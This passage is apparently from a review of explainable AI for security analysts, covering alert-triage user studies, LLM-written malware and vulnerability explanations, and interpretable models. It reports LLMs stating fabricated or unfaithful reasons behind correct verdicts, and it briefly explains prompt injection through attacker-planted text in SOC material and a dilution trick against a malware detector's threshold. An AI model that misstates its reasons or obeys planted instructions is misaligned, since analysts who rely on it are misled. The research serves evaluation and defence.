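To measure accuracy and time, researchers need an experiment in which people judge alerts whose correct answers are known. To isolate the effect of explanations, they also need a group that sees the same verdicts without explanations. Most experiments in security lack such a group.

In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) tested an assistant that chooses which information about a network alert to display, such as packet counts or timing. They trained it on simulated analysts because they had no records of real investigations. In the user study, 13 people sorted alerts into six classes, four of them types of attack or probing. Twelve had never used an intrusion detection system.

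Participants worked in three conditions: with all the information, with only ContextBuddy's selection, and with that selection plus the option of changing it. In every condition they also saw SHAP scores for and against each class. Singh and colleagues did not have the interface recommend a class, because people can over-rely on a recommendation that comes with an explanation.

| | All information | ContextBuddy's selection | Selection the user could change |
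|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65.4% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
| Seconds per alert | 187 | 142 | 183 |
| Confidence in own decision | 79.9% | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Trust in the explanations | 5.23 | 4.95 | 4.94 |

With ContextBuddy's selection, participants were faster and more accurate, but their average trust in the explanations was slightly lower. They also did better than the underlying model, which got 75% of the alerts right by itself, so they were not simply following it.

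The improvement comes from a small number of decisions. Each of the 13 participants judged four alerts per condition, and the number of correct answers rose from 34 of 52 with all the information to 45 of 52 with the selection. Seven of the 11 extra correct answers were on false alarms, which no participant had recognised with all the information. This is encouraging, given how much practitioners complain about false alarms, but each participant saw only one false alarm in each condition.

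The result for the third condition is harder to interpret because that condition always came last, so participants may have been tired, and everyone saw the same four alerts. Some said the full and reduced views pointed to different answers for the difficult alerts, and they did not know which to believe. Singh and colleagues think experts might use the extra control better, but they have not tested this.

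All three conditions had explanations, so the study cannot show whether SHAP scores helped. But beginners did better with fewer, well-chosen features, which fits what Rastogi and colleagues' interviewees said about too much detail.

### Four styles of explanation in a dashboard

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (January 2026) compares styles of explanation. Its author, Mona Rajhans, works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students with a security background each triaged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style, in varying order. One style combined a confidence bar with a written rationale that users could open.

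| | Confidence display | Written rationale | Counterfactual | Confidence plus optional rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Decisions changed after reading | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

The combined style had the highest accuracy, though its lead over counterfactuals was not statistically significant. Counterfactuals took the most time and effort. Participants read the written rationales fastest, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. With the confidence display alone, 42% of participants said they glanced at it but rarely looked at the details.

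This study is better evidence than an interview that the form of an explanation can affect decisions. However, it had no condition without explanations, so we can't tell whether even the confidence display was better or worse than a verdict alone. It also does not report how often the AI's recommendations were right. If they were nearly always right, an explanation style could raise accuracy by making people agree more often, and the same style would do harm in a tool that made more mistakes.

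The paper calls its trust score "trust calibration", but the score comes from a questionnaire about how much people trust the system, so a high score does not show that the trust was deserved. The paper also describes the 23% of decisions changed with the combined style as justified, but it counts any change made after reading the explanation, including a change from a right answer to a wrong one.

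The alerts were also much easier than those in the ContextBuddy study, taking around 20 seconds each instead of two or three minutes. The results apply to quick triage. The published figures combine analysts with students. Rajhans treats the resulting design advice as preliminary because the study had only 24 participants.

### Experiments with more participants

*You Know Why, but Still Rely* (Roch, Sievers and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant experiment for judging whether explanations help. In it, 139 people with cybersecurity knowledge made decisions about blocking malicious internet domains. The study compared separate groups to measure the effect of adding explanations to the AI's output.

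The explanations did not improve performance or increase perceived workload, which is evidence that not every explanation is a burden. Participants with security knowledge reported lower trust after working with the explanations. Their comments suggest that they applied their own criteria and became less certain when they saw the AI's boundary between harmless and malicious domains.

Participants' trust fell but their performance did not improve, so the added doubt does not seem to have helped them tell right verdicts from wrong ones. Lower trust could have improved their decisions if the explanations had exposed bad reasoning, because participants should then have rejected more of the wrong verdicts while still accepting the right ones.

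Roch and colleagues' study should count for more than the other two because it is much larger and measures the effect of explanations more directly. But it covers only one task, judging domain names, and people with security knowledge do not necessarily work in a SOC. A domain name also gives an analyst little to examine. An explanation may help more when it saves an analyst from searching through hundreds of functions or a day of network traffic.

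*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) has the largest group of working analysts among these experiments. It recruited 167 security analysts from outside the company, each of whom triaged 25 emails. The AI group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and was told that its "malicious" verdicts were about 80% correct and its "not malicious" verdicts about 95%. Another 59 analysts saw the emails in the same order but without the verdicts or reasons. A control group of 52 saw them in random order with no mention of AI.

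The middle group lets the researchers separate the effect of a better-ordered queue from the effect of showing the agent's output. The researchers also included emails that the agent had judged wrongly, to test whether analysts still checked its verdicts. But no group saw verdicts without explanations, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the explanations from that of the verdicts.

It also asked the AI group to review every email. The actual product closes emails it considers harmless without showing them to an analyst, so explanations can't help analysts catch errors in those emails.

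Self-reports would not be enough to show whether explanations help analysts. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), 58% of participants in a phishing task reported high trust in an AI collaborator's suggestions and none reported low trust, but that trust may be appropriate or a sign of over-reliance.

### Do analysts mind false alarms more than opacity?

Sceptics can argue that research on explanations addresses the wrong problem, because analysts would rather have fewer false alarms and more context, and explaining how a model reached an incorrect verdict does little to help them.

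The interviews partly support this. Mink and colleagues found that practitioners would drop a tool that raised too many false alarms, but not one that missed some attacks, because every tool misses some and another tool might catch them. One manager said that customers annoyed by false alarms would throw the tool out immediately. *Indicator of Benignity* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a study of false positives in systems that detect malicious domains, also describes fear of false positives as one of the main obstacles to using such systems.

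In Mink and colleagues' study, ten participants named effectiveness, which includes false alarms, as a factor in choosing a tool, and ten named usability, which includes understanding the tool's output. These counts do not show that opacity is a minor concern. One developer thought statistical products were less common on the market because people could not explain them.

The two complaints are also connected, because a false alarm takes up time mainly when the analyst has to work out that it is false. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 of 100 alerts are false and each alert takes ten minutes. An explanation that cut the time for each false alarm to six minutes would save 360 minutes, as would removing 36 of the false alarms. Either approach can lead to missed attacks. Analysts who work faster may dismiss a real attack, and, as one researcher in Mink and colleagues' study pointed out, a model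 tuned to raise very few false alarms may miss many real attacks.

The argument about context is harder to answer with better attribution. A manager compared machine learning to a car's check-engine light, which shows that something is wrong but not what to do about it. The classifier's inputs leave out much of what analysts want to know, such as who owns a machine, what it normally does and how colleagues handled the last similar alert. A more faithful attribution method could not supply this information, so the tool would have to get it from asset lists, past tickets and other alerts.

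## Explanations written by language models

The analysts Rastogi and colleagues interviewed preferred a short reason to a list of feature scores, and a large language model can write one for any alert. How far an analyst can rely on that reason depends on what information the model was given, and three arrangements are common.

| Arrangement | What decides the verdict | What the language model receives | Main use |
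|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | A separate classifier | The classifier's attribution scores | External |
| Investigation | The language model itself | The file, code or log | External |
| Retrieval | Matches with known items, or a separate detector | The item and related material from a database | External, with some internal use |

### Rewriting attribution scores

Ali (2026), in *Design and Development of a Human-Centered Explainable Malware Classification System*, a master's thesis at the University of Turku, builds a typical rewriting system for Windows malware. To avoid EMBER's unreadable hashed positions, Ali computed 618 named features from the dataset's raw records. The system then works in five steps:

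1. A classifier labels the file. The best of the six that Ali tried, a collection of decision trees, was right about 97% of 300 test files.
2. LIME or SHAP ranks the features, and the system keeps the top 10 to 15.
3. A lookup table of about 50 features adds a plain description to each, with the values that suggest malware and the values that suggest harmless software.
4. The system puts all this into a prompt, along with the label and the classifier's confidence.
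5. A small language model on the same computer writes a version for an analyst, a manager or an ordinary user.

The analyst prompt includes an instruction for the language model to explain why the file received its label, but none to assess whether the reasons are good.

In Ali's sample output for a malicious file, the feature for relocations (entries that let Windows load a program at a different address) is zero, so the file has none. But the explanation treats "the presence of relocations" as suspicious, and makes the same mistake about debug information. An analyst might notice because the explanation includes the zeros. The version for the manager leaves out the features, rates the risk as high and recommends blocking the file.

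Ali's automatic check would not catch this error, because it only looks for the names of the top five features in the text. A feature counts as covered even if the text gives its value the opposite meaning. On average, 51% of the names appeared in the analyst versions. Ali judged the quality of the explanations personally and did not run a user study.

### How a spurious feature becomes evidence

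SHAP ranked the compilation timestamp (when the program was built) as the most important feature in all five of Ali's supervised classifiers. A developer should be suspicious of this result, since the date may predict the label only because the malicious and harmless files come from different periods. Connection start times misled Nadeem and colleagues' detector in much the same way.

Ali instead takes the agreement between the classifiers as confirmation that the feature matters, and points out that malware authors often fake timestamps. The feature may therefore have some value. But all five classifiers learned from the same 1,400 files, and a quirk in those files would produce the same agreement. The system collected the first 1,000 files of each class it found and split them at random, so the test files would share the quirk. Retraining without the timestamp and testing on files from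 a later period would help settle the question.

The analyst never sees this doubt. Suppose, hypothetically, that a flagged file dates from March 2018, a month that happens to be common among the malicious training files. SHAP correctly gives the timestamp a high score. The lookup table's only note on timestamps is "Future dates or very old dates can be spoofed". Given these and the malicious label, a language model could easily write that someone has tampered with the timestamp. That would be false, even though the score is faithful and the note is true. The analyst would then have a reason to believe the classifier, when a developer could have seen from the raw ranking that it might have a problem.

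Better attributions do not solve this problem, because even a perfectly faithful method would rank a spurious timestamp first if the classifier relied on it. Awasthi, Vediya and colleagues (2026) warn in *HiFi-XAI* that a language model given poor attributions produces "a well-written but misleading narrative", so they first try to improve the attributions of their intrusion detectors. They compute Shapley values with replacement data modelled on the item's nearest neighbours, to avoid impossible inputs. Their formula requires replacement values that fit the known ones, but their published algorithm draws them from the neighbourhood without that condition.

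Some of the text may not come from the attributions. Awasthi and colleagues fine-tuned their language model on 10,000 generated descriptions, each pairing an attack's name with a standard statement of the attacker's intent. When the model describes an intent, it is repeating what usually goes with that kind of attack. *Interpretable Anomaly-Based DDoS Detection in AI-RAN with XAI and LLMs* (2025) rewrites LIME and SHAP output and adds advice to network operators that goes beyond what feature scores contain.

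### Citing the evidence is not enough

An obvious safeguard is to make the explanation cite the features that mattered to the model's decision. In *Grounded but Misleading*, An, Ng and colleagues (2026) tested whether such explanations can still mislead readers. They took 18 scam messages that a detector had correctly flagged, extracted the ten words with the highest attributions, and had GPT-5.2 write several explanations. Some ignored the words, some presented them as signs of a scam, and some cited them but played them down, for example by calling a suspicious request "routine account verification".

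Readers rated the last group 3.66 on average for being grounded in evidence, but only 3.00 for helpfulness and 3.14 for supporting the reasoning. They partly noticed that something was wrong, but the citations still made the text look well founded. The ratings varied widely between readers. An and colleagues wrote the misleading versions on purpose, so the experiment does not show how often an ordinary system produces them.

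Designers can further restrict what the language model writes. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), which explains alerts about bank accounts used to move stolen money, gives the model ten features with their values, scores and directions. The prompt forbids mentioning other features or speculating, and people review samples of the output. Stating the direction of each score should prevent some misreadings, but these restrictions would still allow the text to cite a spurious feature among the ten.

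*NLLog* (2026) converts log entries into readable sentences before classification. It then shows the analyst up to 15 of these sentences, each with a signed SHAP score, rather than an explanation in free prose. The analyst can read the events and see which ones counted towards the alert. However, the conversion can lose information. With a simple word-based classifier on one set of system logs, F1 was 94.3% on the original templates and 84.7% on the rewritten sentences.

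Language models write less faithful explanations when they aren't given attribution scores. In *Can LLMs Explain AI?*, Freitas, Rodrigues and colleagues asked GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B which features mattered most to random forests trained on three intrusion datasets. They gave the language models descriptions of the features and samples of data and predictions, but no attribution scores. On average, two of GPT-5's top three features matched those of SHAP or LIME, compared with one of GPT-OSS-20B's. On one dataset, both models overrated the user agent (the software that a visitor claims to be using), probably because it sounds relevant to an attack. Its SHAP importance was close to zero.

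Freitas and colleagues then showed 38 people the SHAP and LIME charts and two texts based on them. Thirty-five preferred one of the texts, and three preferred the charts. But 21 considered the charts suitable for technical readers, while 19 considered GPT-5's text suitable for them. Only six participants had advanced knowledge of security. The study measured preference, so it cannot show whether the texts improved decisions.

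### A language model that investigates the file

In an investigation, the language model examines the item and reaches its own verdict. Pedraza Pohlenz, Hadi and colleagues (2026), in *LCC-LLM*, built a system that writes malware reports in this way:

1. Conventional tools take the Windows program apart without running it. They produce decompiled code, diagrams of which functions call which, and a list of suspicious calls.
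2. The system searches several collections of security knowledge for related material.
3. A language model fine-tuned on malware analysis uses both to name the malware family, identify malicious code and list indicators of compromise, such as addresses that defenders can block.
4. The system checks the indicators with a technique called Chain-of-Verification, in which a model drafts an answer, writes questions that would test it, answers them and revises the draft.
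5. A final quality check examines the report before the analyst receives it.

The training data came from about 34,000 malware samples. Across 43 kinds of task, the system's answers had an average semantic similarity of 0.634 to reference answers. The system also passed 10 out of 10 tests of structured analysis on real samples.

Neither result shows that an analyst could act on the reports. Semantic similarity measures how close two texts are in meaning, so a report with one wrong digit in an address would score almost as well as a correct one. A firewall rule based on that report would block the wrong machine. A report can also contain every expected section and still be wrong. The conventional tools are a better safeguard because an analyst can read the decompiled function that the report refers to.

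### Correct verdicts with wrong reasons

The best recent evidence on the reasons language models state comes from source code, where reviewers can compare each claim with the program. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, October 2026) describes a program that removes an entry from an index, later frees the entry's memory, and then writes the entry's name to a log. The last step is a use-after-free flaw, because the program reads memory it has already freed. An outdated comment suggests that removing the entry from the index frees it. The language model correctly classified the code as vulnerable, but it relied on the comment and identified a harmless line as the cause. A programmer who followed the explanation would change that line and leave the flaw in place.

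Hu and colleagues gave 64 pairs of functions to GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, Gemma 4 and Sonnet 5. Each pair was a function with a use-after-free flaw and its patched version. Two security experts reviewed the models' answers.

| Model | Correct verdicts | Named the right type of flaw | Called both versions vulnerable | Made claims nobody could verify from the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60% | 16% | 44% | 19% |
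| GPT-5.6 | 59% | 13% | 33% | 28% |
| Gemma 4 | 46% | 3% | 58% | 22% |
| Sonnet 5 | 59% | 13% | 42% | 34% |

About 60% of the correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. That figure probably includes invented paths through the program, since unverifiable claims alone are less common in the table. Sonnet 5 also cited outside knowledge, such as catalogued vulnerabilities, in 44% of its answers, and the reviewers judged 61% of those claims wrong. The reviewers may have been too strict. For example, they rejected a citation of CVE-2019-6974 because it concerns a reference-counting error, but that error is in the function under review and leads to a use-after-free.

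*Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 30.3% of correct verdicts came with hallucinated or causally wrong reasoning. The two estimates count different things, because an unverifiable claim may still be true. Stronger models have come out since both studies, so both percentages may be out of date.

Reviewers were much more favourable in *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026), rating the explanations of four smaller models between 1.84 and 1.94 out of 2 on average. The models that were worse at detecting flaws were also worse at explaining them. This may partly account for the disagreement with Hu and colleagues, whose pairs were so difficult that the models did little better than guessing. Raters may also give high marks to a convincing but false explanation if they do not trace every claim through the code.

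Having another language model judge the text does not reliably catch these errors. In the example above, the judge also accepted the outdated comment as accurate. Hu and colleagues' tool, VERA, makes the explanation easier to check. It requires the language model to record each pointer (a variable that holds a memory address), each operation that allocates, frees or reads memory, and the resulting states. A program then checks whether those variables and operations exist in the code and whether the recorded steps support the verdict, using a language model only for questions of meaning. VERA found 87% of the reasoning errors that a language model judging free text had missed. Flaws were as common behind correct verdicts as behind incorrect ones, so an analyst cannot infer sound reasoning from a good detection record.

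Developers can also use these records to improve the model. If it repeatedly overlooks operations that free memory, they can add examples of those operations to the training data.

### Whether the stated reasons drove the verdict

An explanation that is entirely true of the code may still be unfaithful, because the model could have recognised a familiar pattern and composed the reasons afterwards. VERA cannot detect this because it checks the reasons against the program, not against what happened inside the model.

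*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) adapts the removal test described earlier to the reasons a model states when triaging money-laundering alerts. It removes evidence that the model cited as critical, runs the model again, and checks whether the model stops citing that evidence and moves its decision in the expected direction. It also makes irrelevant changes, such as reordering equivalent transactions, which should not change the decision. For code, the equivalent would be to repair the line that the model identified as faulty and run the model again.

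Hu and colleagues' pairs come close to this test. When a model labels a function vulnerable both before and after the patch, the flaw that the patch removed probably did not determine the label. This happened in a third to more than half of the pairs. The evidence is still indirect, because the patch repairs the real flaw, which may not be the one the model described.

Research on general tasks is somewhat more encouraging. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gives one model's explanation to five other models, which predict the first model's answer to an altered input. The explanations improved the predictions, so they contained information about the first model's behaviour. Some were still so misleading that all five models got the answer wrong. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines explanations in which the model states what change would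 have reversed its answer, and notes that earlier work raised doubts about their reliability.

For now, an analyst can use a language model's stated reasons as leads to check. They are weaker grounds for overruling the model, and a developer should not treat them as a record of how the model works.

### Retrieving evidence that the analyst can check

A retrieval system shows the analyst something that exists outside the language model. Karbab (2026), in *AsmRAG*, detects malware by comparing its functions with a database of known ones:

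1. The system disassembles the program and discards functions that resemble common library code.
2. A language model turns each remaining function into a list of numbers, such that functions which do the same thing should get similar lists even if their instructions differ.
3. For each function, the system finds the most similar functions in the database. If enough of the close matches are malicious, it flags the function.
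4. If the flagged share of all the functions examined exceeds a threshold, it labels the program malware and assigns it to the family with the most similar code.
5. It selects the flagged function that best matches that family, and a language model explains the resemblance.

On 40,814 programs, AsmRAG reached an F1 score of 96.5% for detecting malware and 95% for identifying its family. The analyst receives a function from the suspicious program and a matching one from known malware, and can check the language model's description against the code. The matches also determine the verdict, as the weights do in Drebin. However, the analyst cannot see why the system rates two functions as similar, because it compares them using the lists of numbers.

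An attacker can exploit the threshold on the flagged share by hiding malware in a larger program. In a hypothetical example, the threshold is 10% and 30 of a program's 200 functions match known malware. The share is 15%, so the analyst gets an alert and an explanation. If the attacker hides the same 30 functions in a program with 1,000 functions, the share is only 3%. AsmRAG then classifies the program as harmless and shows no evidence, although it has found 30 matches. Karbab acknowledges another risk, that the system may mistake a malicious encryption routine for library code and discard it. Malware with entirely new code would have no close match to retrieve.

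Retrieval can also help developers debug the tool. If a false alarm comes from a match with an ordinary function that someone labelled malicious, the developer can correct that one entry.

*PAIEL*, by Kaneko, Okada and colleagues, retrieves documents instead of code. It is designed for alerts about industrial and building-control networks, whose protocols many analysts do not know well. It reads the identifiers in a flagged packet, looks up the operation they stand for in a database built from the protocol's specification, and searches the specification for related passages, which it can condense. A language model then uses this material to explain the packet.

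In one case, a packet wrote the value 12 to a file. Without the specification, the language model said the data was 12 bytes long, but with it, the model correctly described 12 as the content. The overall accuracy rating did not rise, however. A network expert who co-wrote the paper gave the plain language model 4.86 out of 5 for accuracy and PAIEL 4.84. Relevance rose from 3.18 to 3.82 with PAIEL.

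Seven SOC analysts compared the two on their own packet files and rated them from 1 to 5.

| Statement rated | Plain language model | PAIEL |
|---|---|---|
| Would want to use it | 2.57 | 4.29 |
| Reduces analysis time | 3.86 | 4.43 |
| Output is easy to read | 3.71 | 3.29 |
| Helps to tell normal from abnormal traffic | 3.43 | 3.29 |

The last row is low because PAIEL receives no information from the detector, although Kaneko and colleagues present it as explaining why a packet caused an alert. It can explain that a packet contains a command to overwrite a file on a device, but not why the detector flagged it. Its use is purely external, and it helps analysts understand the event more than it helps them decide whether the alert is true. The time savings are the analysts' opinions, not measurements.

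Retrieved evidence makes it more practical to check explanations automatically, but the checks also need testing. *CyberCane* (2026), a phishing detector, compares its explanations with the evidence it retrieved. Its checker rejected all 30 plausible but wrong explanations in a test, while an earlier keyword-based checker had accepted all five of those that invented a similarity to known emails. Human review was less reliable. An annotator marked 28.8% of 260 sentences as contradicted by the evidence, but in a later check most of these labels were attributed to the annotator's mistakes, since 213 of the 260 sentences only restated a field on the screen.

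### Assistants in working SOCs

Evidence about assistants in daily use is scarcer than evidence about prototypes. Ndichu and colleagues found that only a small share of the 87 core studies in their survey came from production or field use. They class a randomised trial of Microsoft Security Copilot, a commercial assistant, as vendor or preprint evidence, which they rank below peer-reviewed trials with analysts.

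The phishing agent in the trial of 167 analysts described earlier gives written reasons with each verdict. It is an example of the investigation arrangement, so the doubts about stated reasons apply to it.

Ndichu and colleagues recommend that studies of generative assistants measure the rate of invented claims, the change in investigation time, the analyst's workload and resistance to prompt injection. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material the model will read. This matters more here than in most uses of language models, because attackers wrote much of what a SOC assistant reads. An and colleagues list prompt injection among the ways an explanation could come to play down a correct warning. A malware author could also deliberately plant a misleading comment like the outdated one that accidentally misled a model in Hu and colleagues' example.

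## Whether one explanation can serve both readers

The argument for giving developers and analysts separate explanations rests on three claims:

- A developer needs to see the features that the model used, including any spurious ones.
- An analyst needs an account of behaviour, in units that they can inspect or act on.
- Turning the developer's version into the analyst's version discards detail or hides it.

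If all three are true, no single display can serve both readers well. Suppose a detector flags a connection, and an attribution method divides up the case for the verdict as follows. (The numbers are invented.)

| Feature | Share of the case | What a summary of behaviour could report |
|---|---|---|
| Start time | 40% | Nothing |
| Source port | 25% | Nothing |
| Destination port | 20% | The machine contacted a web server |
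| Bytes sent | 15% | It sent very little data |

A tool that reports only behaviour would show the analyst that the machine contacted a web server and sent very little data. This is true and easy to check, but it covers only 35% of the case and would not show a developer that the detector relies on the start time. The full list gives the developer two features to remove, but it puts these useless features at the top of the analyst's screen. Function scores like FINER's also lose detail, because the total does not show which instructions produced it.

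The conflict is weaker where the features already mean something to the analyst. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a payment-fraud detector whose users have "partially competing" requirements. Analysts need explanations that help them overrule wrong decisions quickly, while data scientists need to see whether the important features are changing over time and why false alarms cluster. Yet the analysts' explanations are lists of features, presumably because payment details are more familiar to them than byte counts or opcodes would be.

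### When one person does both jobs

Nadeem and colleagues argue that a model's designers and users often work in different departments or even different organisations. Some researchers assume instead that the same person builds the model and handles its alerts, in which case separate explanation designs may seem unnecessary.

Even someone who does both jobs needs different displays for them, because triage concerns one item and debugging usually requires comparing many. In the fraud example, false alarms might cluster around one type of merchant, and no explanation of a single payment would reveal that. It therefore makes more sense to design explanations for tasks than for job titles.

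Job titles can also be too broad. The fraud detector's users include both customer service agents and professional analysts, and the study acknowledges that a single score for "users" does not capture the difference between them.

### When the analyst has to notice a mistake

A summary of behaviour can hide information that would make an analyst doubt the verdict. Bhusal and colleagues want explanations to "mitigate blind faith" in a model, but the summary in the example above could increase it, because the analyst might assume that the two true statements about the connection were the reasons for the alert.

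This objection shows that analysts need some of the developer's information, though perhaps not the whole list. The tool could add that 65% of the case has no known link to an attack. This would not justify dismissing the alert, since the machine may still be infected, but the analyst would know to rely on other evidence and could send the full list to the developer.

A record of past performance might also help. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) reports interviews with fraud analysts who had used explanations in an experiment. They suggested that seeing how accurate an explanation had been for previous transactions would help them trust it. A security alert could show, for example, that analysts confirmed 12 of the last 40 alerts with the same main reason.

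The fraud analysts also differed in how they used explanations. One treated them as pointers to data worth checking. Another stopped using them if they made no sense, and worked much faster that way. A third read them carefully and double-checked them. Ignoring a senseless explanation may save the analyst time, but the developer will not hear about a possible fault unless the tool makes it easy to report.

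### Layered displays

A layered display starts with a short explanation and lets the reader open more detail. This could keep the detail available to developers without forcing every analyst to read it. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* recommends this approach for security analysts. It also recommends showing separately how confident the model is, why it reached its verdict, and what would have changed the verdict. Participants had found it confusing when an interface mixed them.

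*Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026) describes a tool in which a conventional program searches source code for weaknesses and a language model explains what the program finds. In the first of the tool's two designs, readers chose a beginner, intermediate or advanced level, and the model rewrote the entire explanation for that level. Participants found the explanations too long and wanted the key information at a glance.

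The second design first shows every reader a title, the type of weakness and a one-sentence summary. Below that are sections on what the problem is, why it matters, where it is and how to fix it, and readers can open a more detailed discussion. They can also open the original program's message, word for word, so they can compare the language model's account with the finding it is supposed to explain.

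*PROVEX* (2025) applies explanation layers to a detector that examines which programs on a machine started other programs or opened connections. It highlights the most unusual links in a graph of the attack and adds a short text. For example, it might report that a web server started a command shell for the first time. Such a statement could serve both readers, since it explains why the model flagged the event and describes something an analyst can investigate. But the evidence that the layers help is weak, consisting of feedback from peers and the researchers' own analysis of one attack scenario.

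The best experimental support for layered explanations is the result reported earlier, in which a confidence bar with an optional written rationale gave the highest accuracy of the four explanation styles tested. But both layers were meant for analysts, so the experiment did not test whether the display could also help a developer find a fault.

Layers keep the detail available, but analysts can still miss it. Many participants in the same experiment rarely looked beyond the confidence display. If a warning about spurious features is two clicks down, many analysts will never see it. Anything that could change the analyst's decision should be in the top layer, even if the features behind it are further down.

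### How faithful an analyst's explanation must be

Siva Kumar, Wicker and Swann (2017), in *Practical Machine Learning for Cloud Intrusion Detection*, describe detection tools that Microsoft's own analysts use to protect Azure, the company's cloud service. They suggest showing analysts the features that most affected the score, but do not think this has to be a "statistically sound explanation". Features interact, so a sound explanation might have to list many of them and overload the analyst. They prefer to treat the features as "breadcrumbs" that lead the analyst in the right direction.

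For an unusual program, the breadcrumbs might be that it ran from a temporary folder or came from a browser just after someone downloaded a PDF. For a suspicious login, Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest the phrase "high speed of travel to an unfamiliar location" instead of numbers.

Practitioners in the interviews described earlier feared that wrong explanations would waste their time or convince them that a real attack was a false alarm. This seems to contradict the advice from Microsoft, but an explanation can be flawed in different ways:

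- It can be incomplete, leaving out features that mattered to the model.
- It can be unfaithful, citing a feature that the model did not use.
- It can be false about the event, for example by naming the wrong folder.

Concern about overloading analysts is a reason to accept incomplete explanations, but not unfaithful or false ones. An unfaithful clue, which misrepresents how the model reached its output, may still lead the analyst to the attack if it is true of the event, but a false clue sends the analyst to look for something that did not happen.

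An explanation that is true and faithful to the model can still be dangerous if it is incomplete and the analyst is deciding whether to dismiss an alert. Suppose the tool shows only one breadcrumb, the temporary folder. The analyst knows that installers often run from there and closes the alert, because the folder seems to be the model's only reason. But the model had also responded to encoded input, which Siva Kumar and colleagues associate with attackers. The tool could reduce this risk by stating that it has left out other reasons and letting the analyst open them.

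The more harm a wrong breadcrumb does, the more often breadcrumbs have to be right. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a good breadcrumb saves six minutes and a bad one wastes ten. If 80 of 100 breadcrumbs are good, analysts save 480 minutes and lose 200, for a net gain of 280. If only 60 are good, they save 360 minutes and lose 400. Breadcrumbs save time overall only if more than 62.5% of them are good. An analyst quoted earlier expected information that was right 60% of the time to be worthwhile, but under these assumptions it would waste more time than it saved, even before counting any missed attacks.

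Neither position is based on a measurement of this kind. Siva Kumar and colleagues draw on their experience at Microsoft, and the practitioners described what they feared could happen.

### Rudin's case for readable models

All of this assumes that the model needs a separate explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that for important decisions people should instead use models they can read directly. A developer and an analyst could then read the same model, and neither would have to wonder whether an explanation was faithful to it.

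Rudin argues that a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that matched the black box perfectly could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user does not know when. The developer also has to troubleshoot two models instead of one.

This argument is strongest against explanations that imitate the whole model, such as Trustee's decision trees. An attribution is not meant to replace the model, so it can be correct about one verdict while leaving a lot out. Rudin would call many attributions summaries of predictions rather than explanations.

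For structured data with meaningful features, Rudin rejects the usual objection that readable models are less accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions much more. In another example, three rules about age and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses more than 130 factors.

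Rudin also gives a general reason to expect readable models to exist. A limited dataset usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy. The larger and more varied this set is, the more likely it is to include a simple one. This is a plausible argument rather than a proof, and finding the simple model can be hard. One way is to search for the model f that minimises

(share of training items that f misclassifies) + λ × (number of conditions in f)

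Here λ is the penalty for each additional condition. If λ is 0.01, the search adds a condition only if doing so reduces the error by at least one percentage point. That may be reasonable for many decisions, but security tools examine so many harmless items that smaller differences matter. Raising the false-alarm rate by half a percentage point produces 5,000 more alerts per million harmless files.

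Rudin's examples come from outside security, and the condition that features be meaningful often isn't met in security. Nadeem and colleagues' small decision tree, for example, nearly matched their black box at first, but fell 16 percentage points behind when they removed the start time and source port. It had seemed competitive because both models were using the same shortcuts. A larger tree might have done better, but it would have been harder to read.

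Nadeem and colleagues still favour readable models, though only 25.9% of the studies they reviewed used them. They expect these models to lose less accuracy in security than elsewhere, because of attackers and spurious features. Their example supports part of their case, since anyone could see the tree's faults by reading it.

### Logic explained networks

In *Explainable Malware Detection with Tailored Logic Explained Networks*, Anthony, Giannini and colleagues (2024) tried to combine a neural network's accuracy with readable rules. They used EMBER, the Windows malware dataset, but replaced its features with yes-or-no ones, such as whether a file has a digital signature. This avoids the unreadable hashed positions discussed earlier.

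The network explains a verdict on one file by joining the most relevant statements with "and". One rule for a malicious file was:

high-entropy section AND not a DLL AND no debug information

High entropy means the bytes look random, and a DLL is a library that other programs load. To explain the malware class as a whole, the system joins many such rules with "or".

With 1,000 statements as input, the network correctly classified 92.3% of 200,000 test files and wrongly flagged 6.5% of the harmless ones. Published black boxes that reported their accuracy on the same dataset had reached 93.3% to 95%. The best of these made about a third fewer errors than the network and wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless files, though Anthony and colleagues describe the network as competitive. On samples of 5,000 files, the network's accuracy was 87%, compared with 62% to 72% for earlier systems that learn logical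 rules.

These are the network's results, and the rules do not always agree with the network. Anthony, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Logically Explainable Malware Detection*, compared three ways of combining the rules for single files into a rule for all malware:

- The raw method joins the most frequent rules.
- The standard method favours the most accurate rules and keeps those that improve the result on separate data.
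- The tailored method, which Anthony and colleagues developed, selects rules by precision, in order to reduce false alarms.

The table shows how often each combined rule agreed with the network, and how many terms the rule contained.

| Input statements | Raw | Tailored | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100%, 65 terms | 86%, 4 terms | 81%, 13 terms |
| 15 | 98%, 10,110 terms | 85%, 49 terms | 78%, 10 terms |
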